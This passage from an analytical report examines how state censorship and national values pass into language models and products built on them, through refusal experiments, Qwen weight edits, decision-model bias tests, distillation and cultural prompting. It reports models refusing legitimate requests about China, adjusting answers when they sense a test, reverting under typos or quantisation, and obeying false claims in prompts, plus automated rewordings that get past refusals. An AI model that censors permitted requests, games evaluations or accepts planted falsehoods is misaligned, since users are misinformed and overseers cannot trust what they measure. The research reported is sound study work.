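| Four American | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 15.0 | 0.5 |
| Two small open-weight | 36.8 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 48.6 | 5.6 |

Kimi, for example, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city, but when asked about Chinese cities, it declined and pointed the user to official channels. General caution can't explain this difference, because a cautious model would refuse both requests.

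The American models also refused more often when the setting was China, although China's law does not bind their developers in the same way. Perhaps they had learned that organising a petition there can endanger the person who asks. Whatever the reason, something similar could explain part of the Chinese models' gap of 62 percentage points, but probably not most of it, since the American gap is only 23 points.

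Research on Chinese internet censorship has found that censors often tolerate criticism but remove posts that could lead to collective action. The models followed a similar pattern. Chinese models' refusal rates rose by 27 percentage points when a request asked for help with organising and by 15 points when it opposed the government. They refused 54% of requests to organise people in support of the government. These refusals fit the Interim Measures' concern with social mobilisation and would be strange if the aim were only to suppress opposition.

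But the models were less selective than the censors. They refused 42% of requests that only criticised a government. That is an average across all three settings, so the rate for criticism of China was presumably higher. When the researchers asked the models to classify the requests rather than help with them, three of the four correctly labelled 95% of such criticism as not mobilising anyone. Since they could make this distinction, a more likely explanation for the refusals is that developers risk punishment for allowing too much and lose little by blocking too much. Liu, Yu and colleagues can't separate this from the possible effects of ordinary safety training or of state media in the training text.

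The researchers also don't claim that regulation caused the refusals, because the models differ in many ways besides their developers' legal duties. A broader comparison in the same paper shows how easily such differences can mislead. The gap between Chinese and American refusals was 18.4 points wider for harmful political requests than for other harmful requests. But when the researchers reassigned the eight models to the two countries in every possible way, 24% of the assignments gave a difference at least as large. The difference also disappeared when GPT-4o and Gemini were left out. The comparison between cities is much stronger evidence, because it holds the model and the task constant.

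Asking in Chinese reduced the gap between China and other settings to about 20 points, partly because more answers avoided the task without refusing, for example by heavily qualifying the help. About 23% of the answers in Chinese did this, compared with 2% of those in English, and an audit that counts only refusals would miss them. The refusals were also easy to get around. When the Chinese models first refused a request in English, an automated search found a rewording that worked in 74.5% of cases. An ordinary user who wants a petition drafted may give up after the first refusal, but a more determined user will probably get it.

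### Images, approved answers and downloaded copies

In *The party's AI*, Ryan and colleagues tested whether the restrictions extend to pictures. With funding from the Human Rights Foundation, they assembled 200 images likely to trigger censorship and showed them to Chinese models. They examined how often the models responded, which keywords and language they used, and how much their descriptions differed in meaning. They concluded that censorship of images operates at several layers, not only in the models. Choosing sensitive images is a good way to find censorship, but it can't show how often users would encounter it. Image censorship matters for agents because many of them read scanned documents and screenshots. Ryan and colleagues also have a clear point of view, since they describe a Chinese system of state control and recommend policies against it.

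*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), another study that used censored images, reports that the models are shifting from refusing to giving state-approved answers. Text models do both. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), the German company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive topics. The models gave balanced answers in only 17% to 41% of cases, and otherwise repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused. Aleph Alpha sells AI in Europe and gains if buyers distrust Chinese models, so it would be useful for someone else to repeat the test.

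Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026) reports that researchers at the China Media Project got Alibaba's Qwen3 to describe guidelines for keeping its answers about China positive. Models can invent such descriptions, so this is weaker evidence than a count of their actual answers.

Refusals can also look like good safety behaviour. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tests whether models will help with information operations, which are organised attempts to manipulate public opinion. Chinese models complied less than most Western ones, which would normally suggest they were safer. The researchers then tested requests about 50 well-founded claims critical of China, such as that its military violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests about harmless claims but only 18% of those about the claims critical of China. Some of the blocking came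 from the provider's filter rather than the model, so a downloaded copy might comply more often.

Evidence on the weights themselves is strongest for Qwen. In October 2026, CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reported research that found Qwen doesn't acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 Hong Kong protests. CBS News describes the model as programmed for censorship and names Airbnb and Uber among the American firms that use it.

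According to *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026), a digest by the anoni.net community, the company Interpretic AI ran another October test, putting 113 politically sensitive questions in Chinese from an academic study to Qwen3.8-27B. A language model judged 98 of the answers (87%) to be censored. After Interpretic edited Qwen's weights, the number fell to 4. Another company, Hirundo, retrained the programming model Qwen3-Coder to remove such behaviour. On Hirundo's own set of 500 questions, the share of answers judged censored, slanted or propagandistic dropped from 46.6% to 4.0%.

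If changing only the weights removes most of the censorship, much of it must have been in the weights. But both companies publish altered versions of Qwen, so they benefit from reporting high censorship before the changes and low censorship after. Interpretic did not disclose which model judged the answers or whether a person checked them. By 1 November, anoni.net had found no outside replication and no response from the Qwen team. Uncensored answers may also still be wrong.

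The academic study behind Interpretic's questions, by Pan and Xu (2026), offers more independent support. It found that Chinese models refused political questions more often, gave shorter answers and made more errors than models from elsewhere. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the language made less difference than the developer's country.

### Government tests and the Chinese reply

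The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. The center tested downloaded copies on its own servers, so DeepSeek's filters can't have caused the difference. But the center belongs to a government that wants other countries to buy American AI, and it chose which narratives to test. Questions about misleading American narratives might have produced a different ranking.

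A common Chinese reply is that Western critics treat their own values as neutral. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 objects on related grounds to drawing "ideological lines" in AI, and calls on companies to respect the laws of the countries they serve. The American order of 2025 partly supports this reply, because it calls one side's ideas in a domestic argument dogma and presents the result as neutrality. Ryan and colleagues argue that harm from AI in pluralistic countries results from neglect, whereas in China it is "engineered by design". That contrast is too simple, because the American order is also deliberate, and Ryan and colleagues themselves observe that efforts against bias under President Trump now target perceived political bias.

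The reply is weaker on matters of fact. Whether soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in 1989 doesn't depend on anyone's values, and a model that denies it or won't discuss it leaves its user less informed. The reply also doesn't account for the results of the petition experiment, which compares each model with itself and so doesn't need a neutral answer as a standard. A defender of China's rules could still say that every state may treat its own politics as especially sensitive. That would support restricting a service offered in China, but it is much harder to see why it should apply to someone in Kenya or Germany who has downloaded the model, since China's rules were never addressed to them.

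## How values pass to products built on another country's model

Customers of a product built on a Chinese model may not know where the model came from, even though whoever downloaded it does. In *Guided Intelligence*, Colville, Yang and colleagues point out that many Chinese open-weight models have licences that do not require a company to name the model its product is built on. The China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media and propaganda, wrote the report with funding from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency.

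Abeja, a Japanese company with backing from Google and Nvidia and a grant from Japan's industry ministry, built its model on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. When researchers asked the model in Japanese about human rights violations in Xinjiang, it briefly listed the allegations alongside the Chinese government's denials. In one answer it wrote that it came from Alibaba Cloud and was "inclined to support the official position of the Chinese government". A buyer who judged the model by its Japanese maker and its American and Japanese funding would not have expected that answer.

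### What fine-tuning changes and what it leaves

Fine-tuning makes many small corrections to a model. The developer supplies examples of the answers it wants and adjusts the model's weights to make the words in those answers more likely. Training on thousands of translations into Luganda, a Ugandan language, improves the model's Luganda translations. It doesn't push the model's answers about Taiwan in any particular direction, so those answers mostly stay as the original developer left them, though they may drift because the same weights are involved in many topics. To change them deliberately, a company has to notice the problem and then add examples about Taiwan.

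NurAI, a chatbot for Muslims in Malaysia and Indonesia, shows that further training can change some of a model's values more than others. Its Malaysian developer, Zetrix, started from DeepSeek's V3 and added material from Islamic scholars across Southeast Asia. Colville and colleagues asked it how a member of the LGBT community could protect their rights. It replied that Islamic teachings don't permit such conduct and recommended gradual repentance. Chinese models usually give far more permissive answers to moral surveys. But NurAI's answers on Xinjiang still followed the Chinese government's line. Asked in Malay whether Xi Jinping is a dictator, it said that people should not label others hastily, and presented this as an Islamic view. The new training seems to have changed the model's moral outlook a great deal, but to have changed its political answers mainly in how it justified them.

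NurAI's agreement with Beijing may come only partly from its base model. DeepSeek's staff helped build NurAI, and Zetrix runs an AI centre jointly with a Chinese provincial enterprise. Malaysian governments have their own reasons to avoid offending China. The researchers' tests can't show which pro-Beijing views Zetrix failed to remove and which it was content to keep.

How much a product can inherit also depends on which base model it uses. Qwen2.5 would discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre in several languages, whereas the newer Qwen3 refused questions that Qwen2.5 had answered. Some Chinese models openly criticize China. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), an analysis from the American testing company Vals AI, quotes GLM-5.3 Flash answering "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights, and citing the United Nations among its sources. Knowing only that a product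 is built on a Chinese model is therefore not enough to predict its politics.

Trying a model on its original developer's website can also mislead a company choosing a base model. Colville and colleagues found that the downloadable version of Kimi K2 Thinking followed official positions on Taiwan's democracy and religious freedom. The version on Kimi's international website, which could search the web, gave balanced answers on both. The researchers think the search results caused the difference, though they say this needs more study.

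### Sunflower and SEA-LION

In October 2025 Uganda launched Sunflower, which its government calls "the ChatGPT for Uganda". The non-profit Sunbird AI developed it with the government to translate and write in local languages, of which Uganda has more than 40. Sunbird AI had not publicly said that it built Sunflower on Qwen3, but the model's Hugging Face page lists Qwen3 as its base, and prompting Sunflower about this produced the same answer.

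Alex Colville of the China Media Project asked Sunflower several questions in Luganda, three times each. Its answers were balanced on Taiwan's history and international politics but not on China's political system. It described China as a democracy with Chinese characteristics, explained the country's human rights record as a collective approach to rights, and firmly denied that Xi Jinping is a dictator. When asked whether Chinese companies make business harder for Ugandan ones, it mentioned only benefits, such as jobs and expertise, in two of its three answers. The third added that competition had forced local entrepreneurs to work harder to survive.

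Sunflower's answers also seemed lenient toward Uganda's own government. Members of the Ugandan parliament can set their own salaries and are among the best paid in the world, which has caused public anger. Answers from Qwen's models readily mention the controversy. Sunflower's answers attributed the high pay to the members' hard work and the need to attract talented people.

Since Qwen does not give that answer, Sunflower can't simply have inherited it. The Ugandan developers may have trained the model on official material, either deliberately or because it makes up much of the text available in Luganda. Qwen may also be less critical when asked in Luganda, and the article does not specify which language Colville used for the comparison. There is no direct evidence that the government asked for the softer answer. Colville worries more broadly that governments could use such models to control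 what people read in languages that large technology companies neglect.

The test was small, and the article doesn't include Qwen's answers in Luganda to the same questions about China. The test is reasonable evidence that Sunflower sometimes repeats official Chinese positions, but it can't show how often. The article includes no response from Sunbird AI. In Techsoma's coverage, the team presents the project as a way to make Uganda's languages and their speakers more visible. That is a real benefit, since many Luganda speakers may otherwise have only a chatbot that barely understands them.

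Singapore, a much richer country, made a similar choice. Its SEA-LION models are meant to serve Southeast Asian languages better than models trained mainly on English. One variant is built on Qwen, according to *Western startups, sovereign-AI projects such as Singapore's Qwen-based SEA-LION variant* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an essay credited to Claude. Colville and colleagues tested a Singaporean government-backed model trained on Qwen3, a description that fits this variant. The model reproduced Chinese propaganda in some languages but not in others, so testing it only in English or only in Malay could have led to the wrong conclusion about the whole model.

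### Decision models in hiring and moderation

A chatbot's politics are visible in its answers, whereas a decision model returns only a quick verdict, such as hire or reject, with a probability attached, and other software acts on it. The recruiting agent might use one to sort applications before a more expensive model reads any of them, and applicants would not see their scores. If the cut-off were 50, a ten-point drop would eliminate an applicant with a score of 55 but make no difference to one with a score of 90.

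In November 2026 Max Balafoutis, Alex Colville and Shelly Shih published a study of decision models built on Chinese foundation models in *The Strategist*, the website of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. IANS's *Biased Chinese AI models gain ground as firms look to cut costs* (2026) summarises the findings. The models, even those from Western companies, tended not to choose job candidates whose personal interests included support for Xinjiang's independence. When moderating a discussion board, they were likely to remove jokes about Xi.

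The summary does not give the number of candidates or the size of either effect. Some employers would hesitate over an applicant who listed any separatist cause, so the most informative test of the hiring result would compare a Xinjiang cause with a Scottish or Catalan one on otherwise identical CVs. The study is also not fully independent of the evidence on Sunflower and NurAI, because Colville, who moved from the China Media Project to ASPI, worked on all three.

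IANS also reports that, according to the chief executive of the San Francisco company TypeSafe, a quarter of Fortune 500 companies were using its decision model, Jev, two weeks after launch. A British recruitment start-up, IANS adds, uses Jev to screen candidates. The summary does not identify Jev as a Qwen product, so its popularity doesn't show how far Chinese political preferences have spread.

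The only available effect sizes come from Hirundo, which publishes altered versions of Qwen and evaluates and fixes open-weight models for organisations that run them. *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* (Leybovich, 2026) reports Hirundo's test of 17 Qwen-based decision models on 496 pairs of requests. One request in each pair concerned China and the other a comparable event, person or group elsewhere. The models rated how much each request deserved restriction, from 0 to 100. The gap is how much higher the request about China scored on average. The table gives the range of gaps for each version of Qwen that at least two of the models use.

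| Base model | Smallest gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.3 (Base Labs) | 11.0 (StartLux Labs) |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 11.6 (h2o.ai) | 18.1 (vLLM Semantic Router) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 11.4 (StartLux Labs, AutoTrust) | 20.4 (vLLM Semantic Router) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 10.1 (Cloudflare) | 23.1 (vLLM Semantic Router) |

OpenAI's decision model had a gap of −0.2 and Google's had one of 5.1. Leybovich concludes that the bias comes from Qwen, not from the companies that built on it. An update to only the Qwen part of the models gives this some support, because it reduced the gap by 46% to 82% in the 16 models where the gap was sizeable. But the gap differs by up to 13 points between products with the same base, and vLLM Semantic Router's models have the largest gap on all three bases they use. What a company does with Qwen must therefore matter too, whether through its training or the settings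 it supplies. Since Google's model had a gap of 5.1, a few points of the gap may also have nothing to do with Qwen.

Hirundo has a commercial interest in the result and wrote the test itself, so the exact figures deserve little weight until someone else repeats the work. The figures also measure which requests a model would restrict, not how many points an applicant would lose for supporting Xinjiang's independence.

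### How hard the inherited lean is to remove

Colville and colleagues write that developers "struggled to remove" the Chinese government's guidance from models they built on. They tested models from ten companies, including the original Chinese developers, and found none completely free of it. Because they tested finished products, their results cannot show how hard developers tried. A model whose developer tried to remove the guidance and failed would give much the same answers as one whose developer never thought of it. Colville and colleagues also suggest that neglect is common, because thorough retraining takes time and money and requires knowledge of China that most developers lack.

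It also describes how the EU's AI Act may discourage retraining. A company that substantially retrains a model can take on the heavier duties of a provider, while one that uses the model as it is remains a deployer. The German firm might therefore have a legal reason not to retrain its recruiting agent's base model.

Retraining can change a model's behaviour only superficially. Asked in English about the history of Taiwan as "its own country", NurAI gave a balanced answer. When the researchers mistyped "its" as "it's", it gave the official claim that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times. Retraining had perhaps taught the model to respond to particular wordings, so an unusual one brought back the older behaviour. Colville and colleagues report that typing errors had this effect on more than one retrained model. They also cite research in which censorship returned after quantisation,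 which stores a model's weights less precisely so that it can run on cheaper machines. A company that tests only the full-size model may therefore miss censorship in the compressed copy it installs.

Removing a model's refusals does not necessarily remove its point of view. Soon after DeepSeek became famous in early 2025, developers released versions with the refusals edited out, and some people in Silicon Valley considered the problem solved. Colville and colleagues report that, in tests, those versions' answers still contained official Chinese framing. Editing out refusals can make a model answer a question about Tibet, but the answer still depends on what the model has learned about Tibet.

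Interpretic and Hirundo report large reductions for their altered versions of Qwen. If outsiders can replicate these results, they suggest that more targeted changes work better. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), the English edition of anoni.net's digest, describes another Hirundo experiment, in which Qwen3-Coder wrote the same web application for different clients. Standard attacks succeeded against 70% of the applications for an American defence contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese one. After retraining, that gap was no longer statistically significant. In some comparisons, a gap remained between the American contractor and a neutral client. Hirundo attributes this to the type of organisation rather than the country.

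Uren (2026), in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West*, notes that the code was poor whoever the client was, and that CrowdStrike and Booz Allen had earlier found similar biases. Those earlier findings make the original problem more credible, but they don't test the repair. Hirundo used only one task, chosen from 11 because it had the clearest gap, and its experiment can't establish whether anyone created the gap on purpose.

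### Distillation and the American tilt

A developer can also pass on a model's habits without copying its weights. In distillation, one model, the teacher, answers a large number of requests, and the developer trains another model, the student, on the answers. In the classic version the student learns from the teacher's full probabilities. If the teacher gives each possible next word a probability $p_i$ and the student gives it $q_i$, training reduces

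$$L = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

which is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Suppose the teacher would call divorce justifiable 80% of the time. A single example with full probabilities conveys the 80/20 split. Closed American models generally don't reveal those probabilities, so an outsider has to train on the text they write, where each answer takes one side or the other. The student then needs many answers to learn the split, but training still pulls it towards the teacher's view.

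Distillation could therefore explain why Chinese models answer moral surveys much as American ones do. If Chinese developers trained their models on answers from GPT or Claude, the models may have learned attitudes as well as skills. Haslett and colleagues mention this only as a possibility, and some steps in the explanation have stronger evidence than others.

Training models on other models' outputs is well established. The essay published by Hetzscholdt lists examples from both the United States and China, including Stanford's Alpaca, which learned from 52,000 demonstrations generated by an OpenAI model. In some cases, an American model learns from a Chinese one. DeepSeek, for example, trained a version of Meta's Llama on the outputs of its own R1.

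Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and US security agencies have alleged in detail that Chinese companies deliberately copied from American models on a large scale. The accused companies deny it. Claude wrote the essay, and its developer, Anthropic, is one of the accusers, so the essay's summary of the dispute is not neutral. DeepSeek has conceded that the web pages it trained on may include text generated by models such as GPT-4, but denies deliberately including OpenAI's outputs. Some American phrasing could therefore reach a Chinese model without anyone intending it.

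The transfer of moral attitudes is an inference. The essay cites a 2023 study by Gudibande and colleagues in which models trained to imitate ChatGPT picked up its style but gained little of its factual accuracy. Moral attitudes might be copied along with style, since they show in which considerations an answer raises or leaves out. But this would depend on what the developer copied. Answers to relationship questions would teach a model far more about divorce than solutions to programming problems would. Researchers have also found that a model can pick up another model's traits from text that appears unrelated to those traits, but mainly when the two share a base model. A Chinese model trained from scratch on Claude's answers presumably would not share Claude's base model.

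Shared English text is probably a more important cause than distillation. GPT-3 already gave foreign texts an American slant in 2021, when there was no stronger chatbot to copy. Distillation may strengthen such a slant and help explain why models from different companies sound so alike.

An experiment could separate the effects of distillation and pretraining text. Researchers would train one copy of a Chinese base model on an American model's answers to everyday requests, and another copy on Chinese writers' answers to the same requests. If only the first copy moved towards American opinion on the World Values Survey, distillation would be a strong explanation. If the base model was already close to American opinion and both copies stayed there, the pretraining text would be the more likely source.

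## How language, stated location and instructions change a model's answers

Two firms can download the same model and get different answers from it, because a model's output depends on its input as well as its weights. Before the German firm's recruiting agent reads any applications, its input already contains a system prompt, probably in German, along with the firm's name and perhaps a web page about Kenyan school grades. All of this can change the agent's answers without changing the model's weights.

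### Clues about the place of use

A model usually has to infer a user's location from the text it receives. The language of a request is one clue, and the script can be another, since people in mainland China write simplified characters while people in Taiwan and Hong Kong mostly write traditional ones. A system prompt may name the country, and stored details about the user or local web pages that an agent retrieves can also reveal it. Some developers want their models to use such clues. For example, OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025 lets context, background knowledge or a user's history override the weakest defaults without an explicit instruction.

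As a rough picture, suppose a model estimates how likely each possible setting is and mixes the answers it would give in each:

$$P(\text{answer}) = \sum_k P(\text{setting } k \mid \text{clues}) \times P(\text{answer} \mid \text{setting } k)$$

Suppose a model would describe a Chinese policy favourably 70% of the time for a reader in mainland China and 20% of the time for anyone else. If a question in English implies a 10% chance that the reader is in mainland China, the model would answer favourably 25% of the time (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.2). Asking the same question in Chinese might raise that chance to 80% and the share of favourable answers to 60%. If the system prompt adds that the company is American, the chance might drop to 30% and the share to 35%. These numbers are invented and a model need not do this calculation explicitly, but they show how one clue can partly cancel another.

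Some evidence suggests that models form such estimates. Ozerov cites Chen and colleagues (2025), who found that language models represent traits of the user internally, such as gender and education, and that altering this representation substantially changes the answers. But language could also affect the answers for the simpler reason given earlier, that a model draws more on Chinese text when the question is in Chinese. To tell the two explanations apart, an experiment has to change the stated location while keeping the language the same.

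### The Vals AI study of views on China

Ozerov's study for Vals AI, published in October 2026, tested models on hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China and let them answer freely. The questions covered facts, opinions and judgments about what is right, and were written in English, Russian, Spanish, and simplified and traditional Chinese. The headline results cover 25 models: ten Chinese, eleven American, and one each from South Korea, France, Canada and Germany. They include recent releases such as Kimi K3, Qwen3.8 Max, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

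The scale for pro-China lean runs from −1 to +1. An answer counts as pro-China if it agrees with official positions, describes the Chinese government in ways that are positive by Western liberal-democratic standards, or sides with government authority on a question of what is right. Mixed answers score zero.

The headline chart appears to rank DeepSeek R1 as the most pro-China model and Grok 4.7 as the least. Chinese models fill the first six places, but below that Chinese and other models are mixed. South Korea's Solar Pro 4 ranks above four of the Chinese models, and the Chinese model MiMo V2.6 Pro ranks below three American ones. Refusals are not the main cause of the pro-China lean. DeepSeek's latest model often refuses political questions, but other recent Chinese models rarely do and often endorse the official position instead.

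Most of the models, including American ones, gave more favourable answers in simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish. The differences were much larger for the Chinese models. Answers in traditional characters were slightly less favourable than those in simplified ones. This fits both explanations, since the script is a clue to where the reader lives and to where the writers of the training text lived.

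The test of location is more informative. Ozerov used a system prompt to tell each model that it was working inside a company in the United States, mainland China, Russia, Taiwan or an unspecified place. Some models answered more favourably to China when the company was in mainland China than when it was in the United States, and naming the United States generally reduced the pro-China lean. Associations with Chinese text can't fully explain this, because changing one sentence about the company changed the answers to the same questions. At least some of these models seem to adjust their political answers to suit the likely reader.

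That gives a deployer an easy but unreliable way to influence a model's politics. In some routine tasks, models, including OpenAI's most recent image model, inserted official Chinese terms implying that Taiwan is part of China. A German firm that puts its address in the system prompt would still need to check what its agent enters as the country for a degree from Taipei.

### Yes-or-no answers and coding agents

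When Ozerov forced the models to answer yes or no, the results changed, sometimes substantially. The models also showed much more awareness of being tested, and their reasoning included guesses about the expected answer. This supports the earlier objection to forced choices, although forced choices may be a fair guide to software that returns only a verdict. Ozerov found that decision models, including Jev, assigned high probabilities to some pro-China positions.

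Putting Chinese models inside a coding agent had the opposite effect to asking in Chinese. In Ozerov's tests with two coding-agent harnesses, Pi and DeepSeek's own, the models typically refused less, endorsed official positions less and leaned less pro-China. The cause is uncertain. A harness adds a lot of text about programming, which may lead the model to take the user for a foreign professional rather than a member of the Chinese public. A simple test of this would be to translate a harness's instructions into Chinese and repeat the questions. Access to outside information could also matter, since the version of Kimi that searched the web was more balanced about Taiwan than the downloadable one.

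The result is a reason to test a model inside the harness planned for an agent before choosing it. It applies to coding harnesses and questions about China, so it is weak evidence about a recruiting agent, whose instructions would be about people. An agent that answers political questions evenly might still use slanted terms in a document.

### What the scale takes for granted

Vals AI defines its scale from a liberal-democratic standpoint, so not everyone would accept a score of zero as neutral. A model that criticised the Chinese government in every answer would score −1, making it the least pro-China but not the most balanced. The scale also combines factual errors with political opinions. Denying a documented event raises the score, and so does arguing that order matters more than protest, which is an opinion many people hold.

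The ranking of models depends on these choices and on how readers score refusals, which the published chart lets them count as 0, count as +1 or leave out. The scoring of refusals could make a large difference for a model that refuses often, such as DeepSeek's latest.

As in the petition experiment, comparing a model's answers with each other doesn't require a neutral zero point. But a different definition could still shrink the measured gap between its Chinese and English answers. For example, if the extra favourable answers in Chinese were mostly opinions, a scale that counted only factual errors would show a much smaller gap.

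### Asking a model to answer as someone from a country

A deployer can name a culture and ask the model to adopt its perspective, which is called cultural prompting. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) ran an early test in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, a study later extended to models up to GPT-4o. They had five GPT models answer the ten survey questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map, first as an "average human being" and then as an average person born and living in each of 107 countries and territories. They measured the distance between each answer and the country's real position on the map.

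Naming the country in the instruction brought GPT-4o's answers closer to those of local people for 71% of places, GPT-4's for 78% and GPT-4-turbo's for 81%. GPT-4o's average distance from local answers fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and for Jordan it fell from 4.10 to 0.36. But for Finland it rose from 0.20 to 2.43, and for Switzerland from 0.45 to 2.48. GPT-4o's usual answers were already close to those of Finns, so the instruction had little room to improve them. Perhaps the model exaggerated whatever it associated with Finland.

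Ten questions reduced to two scores are a fairly easy test. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) used 63 questions from the World Values Survey and Hofstede's survey, in eleven languages, and collected 332,640 answers from ten models of late 2024 and early 2025. Seven were American, two Chinese and one French. To separate the effect of language from that of naming a culture, the study asked for a human's perspective in the local language, and for a national perspective either in the local language or in English.

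One measure was the correlation across countries between a model's answers to a question and people's answers. On the World Values Survey questions, it averaged 0.23 when only the language changed, 0.38 when the prompt also named the culture, and 0.44 when the prompt named the culture in English. Naming the culture therefore helped more than using its language, and doing both was no better than naming the culture in English. Models' answers matched national differences well on religion and casual sex, where people's answers vary widely, and badly on the importance of politics.

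The other measure compared a model's whole set of answers to 23 questions with those of each population. The table gives average correlations for four of the eleven countries, where 1 would be a perfect match.

| Country the prompt was aimed at | Asked in the local language: match with that country | Match with the United States | Asked in English for that country's perspective: match with that country | Match with the United States |
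|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Russia | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| China | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| India | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.72 |

Cultural prompting made a real difference for Egypt and Russia, but when the models answered as Indians, their answers still resembled Americans' answers far more than Indians'. Across all conditions, the models best matched people in the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Japanese respondents gave answers fairly similar to those of respondents in the other three countries, which helps explain Japan's place in the group. The Chinese models showed the same pattern, which is consistent with Haslett and colleagues' finding that a national persona brings a model's answers closer to Chinese opinion but doesn't make them match it.

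A firm can't assume that a model which writes fluent Portuguese will share the priorities of Brazilians. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) asked models in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese to imagine how random people would respond to various issues, without naming a country. In Google's Gemma family, models that handled a language better also came closer to its speakers' values, but in OpenAI's family this was true only in English.

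### Using a local norm, and believing a false one

Surveys ask about attitudes, but an agent more often has to decide what to do in a particular situation. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) tested models on such decisions with CultureLens, a set of 9,261 scenarios from 75 countries. In one scenario, a guest in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped birthday present, and the model has to advise the host. The documented custom is to set the present aside and open it later. The researchers took the customs from the Cultural Atlas, a reference work on everyday behaviour, and varied the information in the prompt. The table shows the percentage of freely written answers that followed the documented custom.

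| What the prompt contained | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The situation only | 43.7 | 40.4 | 51.9 |
| The country | 58.2 | 63.2 | 74.5 |
| The country and the true custom | 92.6 | 93.1 | 95.5 |
| The country and a false custom | 17.6 | 16.2 | 42.9 |

Arif and colleagues found that when the prompt named no country, the models' advice suited the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand better than other countries, by 22 to 26 percentage points. Naming the country cut this gap to between 7 and 9 points. In all three models, adding "United States" changed internal activity less than adding any other country's name, which may mean that the models assume the United States when no country is named.

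A false statement about the custom reduced suitable answers more than leaving the country out did. Compared with naming the country alone, it lowered their share by 32 to 47 points. The researchers then blocked two of the models, Llama and Gemma, from using the words of the false statement while generating the answer. Llama's share of suitable answers rose from 18% to 58%, almost exactly its level without any stated custom, and Gemma's recovered almost as fully. The models therefore still contained the information about Indonesia, but the false statement had overridden it. True and false statements also took effect at the same stage of processing, which suggests that the models did little to check a claim against what they had learned.

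This matters for agents because they read a lot of unchecked text. If the recruiting agent retrieved a page with a wrong claim about how Kenyans write job applications, it might judge every applicant by that claim. Fine-tuning on examples with false customs raised the share of suitable answers to between 85% and 93% when the stated custom was false, even for countries absent from the training examples, but lowered it slightly when the custom was true. All three models are fairly small, and the largest resisted false claims best, so larger models may resist them better.

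Training a model to favor the reference over the prompt has a drawback that the benchmark can't measure. A reference work describes what is common in a country, and Arif and colleagues accept that customs vary among its people. If an Indonesian user mentions that their family opens presents straight away, the model might correct them even though they are right about their family.

Knowing a country's customs accurately doesn't guarantee that a model will give suitable advice. *CultureForest* (2026) used the same reference work to create 5,378 problems covering 53 countries and regions, each involving three customs. When the models could pick the best of four options, all the leading ones scored above 90%. When they had to judge each option separately and got credit only for judging all four correctly, none scored above 54%. The study concludes that models have much of the relevant knowledge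 but often fail to apply it.

Part of that drop is arithmetic, because a model that judged each option correctly 85% of the time, independently, would get all four right only 52% of the time. The results for open-ended advice avoid this problem, but they use a scale from −100 to 100 and can't be compared directly with the percentages. The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored about 60. The difference between countries is more worrying, since the gap between a leading model's best and worst country was at least 72 points. Extra reasoning before the answer brought only limited gains and sometimes widened the differences between countries.

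### Country versions of a product

Developers can also adapt a product to a country themselves. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes a pilot in Estonia, where a version of ChatGPT for students incorporates the local curriculum and teaching methods. The company presents such versions as an option for governments that want an AI system of their own but can't build a leading model.

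Under the limits described earlier, OpenAI can adapt local versions of its consumer products to customs but can't change the substance or balance of the facts. If a law forces OpenAI to omit something, ChatGPT is supposed to tell the user in each affected response what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. It is likewise supposed to tell the user about anything added. OpenAI has also committed never to use system messages, its hidden instructions to the model, to intentionally compromise objectivity in these products.

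Such a notice is a safeguard because readers who see that something is missing can look elsewhere. It would not help where a government also banned the notice, and under the policy, the law determines what is removed. The Model Spec encourages businesses that build on OpenAI's models to follow the same principles but doesn't require them to. The German firm could therefore instruct an OpenAI model to leave out certain facts for applicants in one country, and the applicants might get no notice, though the firm would still have to follow OpenAI's usage policies.

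A company's rules also do not fully determine what its models write. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet completely follow the Model Spec, and the image model's wording on Taiwan suggests that a product can be slanted even if the company did not deliberately make a version for a particular country.

### Adaptation, stereotypes and telling people what they want to hear

Some answers ought to differ by country. In *What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose*, Ong and Vikati (2026) asked three coding agents 60 questions about programming tools in English and in simplified Chinese. According to the summary on Amplifying, the site that published the study, the share of Chinese suppliers among Kimi K3's recommendations rose from about 1% in English to 32.5% in Chinese, and GLM-5.2's rose from 3% to 49.3%. All three agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code, began to give separate advice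 for users inside and outside China.

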